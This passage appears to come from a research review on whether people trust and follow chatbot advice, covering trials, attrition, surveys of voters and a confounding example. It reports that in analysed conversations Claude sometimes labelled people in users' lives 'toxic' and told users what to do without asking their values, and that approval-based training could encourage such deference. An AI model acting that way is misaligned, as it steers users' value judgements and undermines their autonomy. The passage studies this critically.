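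Giving the chatbot personal information raised the reported rate of following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In the relationship trial, by contrast, personalisation made advice less welcome on the first day. Both results could be right, because the relationship trial measured attitudes straight after a conversation, while this trial measured reported behaviour weeks later.

Several weeks after the conversation, well-being was about the same among people who followed the advice as among people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Heavy reliance on advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good, even on personal matters where people can see some of the results.

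Changes of opinion seem to fade more than Teng and colleagues' two-week follow-up of moral judgements suggests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after a persuasive conversation. About 14% of the AI's original effect on their attitudes remained, at least as large a share as for human persuaders. In another of the paper's experiments, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. But these people had only one conversation, whereas a regular user can encounter the same slant every week.

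### Who is left at the end

Long-term users can look more trusting than people in general because people can quit a chatbot or study they dislike.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Italian adults had four weekly conversations with language models about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Participants rated their trust in language models before each conversation and reported afterwards how far it had changed their opinion, so researchers can check whether higher trust one week comes before a larger change of opinion. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 of those. Each person discussed the same topic every week, so the data can't show whether trust moves from one subject to another.

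Dropout is a more serious problem in studies without random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

| Study | Use of AI | Started | Still there at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for four weeks | 1,996 | 91% |
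| Akbulut and colleagues | Daily for five days | 1,107 | 90% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, then a survey 2–3 weeks later | 2,302 | About 95% |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Weekly for four weeks | 2,644 registered | 31% |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Their own use over about a year | 1,182 | 37% |

In the first three studies, the groups lost similar shares of people, so comparisons between the groups are probably sound. Averages over time should be interpreted more carefully. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who finished, so the daily rise in perceived competence can't come from dissatisfied people leaving partway through, but that rise describes only people who were willing to come back four times.

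### Records of real conversations

Researchers can avoid the artificial setting of a trial by studying what people ask chatbots in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work. They used Clio, an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, to rate conversations for three risks:

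- the user could come away with false beliefs about reality;
- the user hands moral or other value judgements to the AI;
- the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on values, such as what to write to a partner.

The second category is close to deference on contested questions. In some conversations, Claude called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the user. In others, users asked permission for everyday decisions and told the AI that it knew better than they did.

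Sharma and colleagues treat deference as harmful only when it leaves people with false beliefs, with judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm rather than harm itself. They did find some users who regretted sending messages the AI had written, including one who said "it wasn't me".

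The most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, so severe cases of handing over value judgements were even rarer. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The overall rate includes conversations about code, recipes and spreadsheets, so it can be low even if people often defer when they ask about values. For example, with invented numbers, if one conversation in 2,000 contained a severe case of handing over a value judgement, and one in 50 raised a question of value, the rate among conversations that raised such a question would be one in 40.

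Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to others. The share of such conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Both findings come from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, and the people who give feedback may have changed over the year. Still, the ratings suggest that training a chatbot on users' immediate approval could encourage deference.

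Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could see someone ask for a moral verdict but not whether the same person had spent the previous month getting working code from Claude. They also couldn't see whether users believed the verdicts they read.

### Stated trust in different subjects

Surveys can reach people who never use chatbots. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 members of a representative American panel to read about either three advances in AI or three scientific advances that didn't involve AI. Participants then rated how much they trusted each advance.

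| Subject | AI advance | Other advance | Trust in the AI advance, compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Detecting cervical cancer from images | mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 standard deviations lower |
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 lower |
| Dating | Romantic chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of love | 1.22 lower |

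The two dating articles differ in much more than whether they involve AI. One describes a product that some readers may find sad or creepy, and the other describes a discovery about hormones. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people trust AI with their health but not with their romantic lives. The size of each gap depends heavily on which articles the researchers picked. Participants also rated news, not advisors, so the results don't show whose advice they would take. The survey took place in spring 2024, when many people had little experience of chatbots.

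A much smaller study, *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), did ask people whom they would consult. It gave 55 Colombian students 30 factual, emotional and moral scenarios, such as finding the year the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. For each one, the students chose among an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest.

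Students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. In nine mostly factual scenarios, they chose AI 74% of the time, but they mostly chose people in the social and moral scenarios. Their general trust ratings predicted these choices poorly. They had rated AI below peers (3.2 compared with 3.6) but chose it slightly more often, probably because so many of the scenarios were factual.

The claim in the paper's title has less support. The researchers trained models to predict which students would choose AI in three scenarios, and found that students with less trust in people were more likely to choose it. But the models' predictions were only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

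Still, the study suggests that people distinguish between checkable and contested questions when they decide whom to ask. The researchers grouped the students by their choices across all 30 scenarios combined, so the groups don't show whether students who chose AI for facts were also more likely to choose it for moral questions.

### Voters who ask a chatbot

Surveys of voters show the same mismatch between trust and use. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 poll in which people trusted AI about as little as they trusted politicians and advertising executives. Yet when the researchers surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, said they had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. Politics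 was as common a use as work or education.

The share depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked people where they got their political information, only 9% picked chatbots, while 54% picked television. Some people may not count an occasional question to a chatbot as a source of news. Chatbot use has also grown considerably since 2024, so both figures are probably out of date.

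Among people who had used chatbots for political information, 89% found them useful, 87% found them accurate and 62% thought them politically neutral. About half felt that a chatbot had influenced their perspective, and 40% said it had affected whether they would vote, mostly by encouraging them to. The survey didn't include a check of the answers people received, and people are poor judges of whether they have been persuaded. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, most participants denied being influenced, although the results showed an influence.

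The same team tested accuracy separately in randomised trials. In the first, 1,147 people researched political issues such as immigration and climate change with a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users finished 6% to 10% faster. So some reliance on chatbots for political facts seems reasonable, at least on well-documented issues.

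Participants also became more progressive on the political issues they researched, about as much with a chatbot as with a search engine. A chatbot can therefore influence people's views on a contested question through the facts it supplies, without anyone deferring to its opinion. But since internet search had a similar effect, this isn't evidence of any special trust in AI.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to beliefs. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the many experiments in which chatbots changed people's minds. Shifts caused by a chatbot that always favours one side would not cancel out in this way.

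### From technical work to questions of value

People who use AI a lot seem more willing to bring it personal matters. Before the month-long trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have done so, and most of the people who had done so used general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT rather than companion apps. In the trial of personal advice, Luettgau and colleagues found that experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to say they followed the advice.

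Neither study measured whether people used AI for technical work in particular, and companionship isn't the same as moral or political advice. A survey could easily find that people who use chatbots for spreadsheets also ask them more moral questions, even if no trust carried over from one use to the other, as an example with invented numbers shows.

In a hypothetical sample, 500 people are at ease with AI and 500 are wary of it. Of those at ease, 80% use it for technical work and 40% ask it moral questions. Among the wary, the figures are 20% and 10%. Within each group, using AI for technical work has no effect on whether people ask it moral questions.

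| | Technical users | Who ask moral questions | Others | Who ask moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At ease with AI | 400 | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| Wary of AI | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Technical users are twice as likely to ask moral questions, purely because more of them were already comfortable with AI. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the same general optimism made it hard to measure how far beliefs carried over between tasks.

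A survey could ask about general attitudes and compare people who give the same answers, but it would miss differences that its questions don't capture, such as convenience. The shopkeeper might ask her chatbot about the election because it is already open at eleven at night, when her friends are asleep. The influence could also run the other way, if someone who first turned to a chatbot after a divorce later discovers that it can do accounts. And people whose chatbots kept getting formulas wrong may have given up on them, leaving heavy users who have had unusually good experiences.

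With records of the same users over time, researchers could check whether people start to ask about values after a run of successful technical work, and whether they ask less after a run of failures. But a new job or a personal crisis might change both technical use and questions about values at once.

A study that gave a chatbot set up for technical work to a randomly chosen half of a company's staff would be more convincing. Months later, researchers could ask all the staff where they had turned for advice on moral and political questions. If those given the chatbot had turned to chatbots more often, access to technical help would be the cause. To find out whether trust or just habit explained the effect, researchers would still need something like the missing transfer experiment, with good and bad technical help assigned at random.
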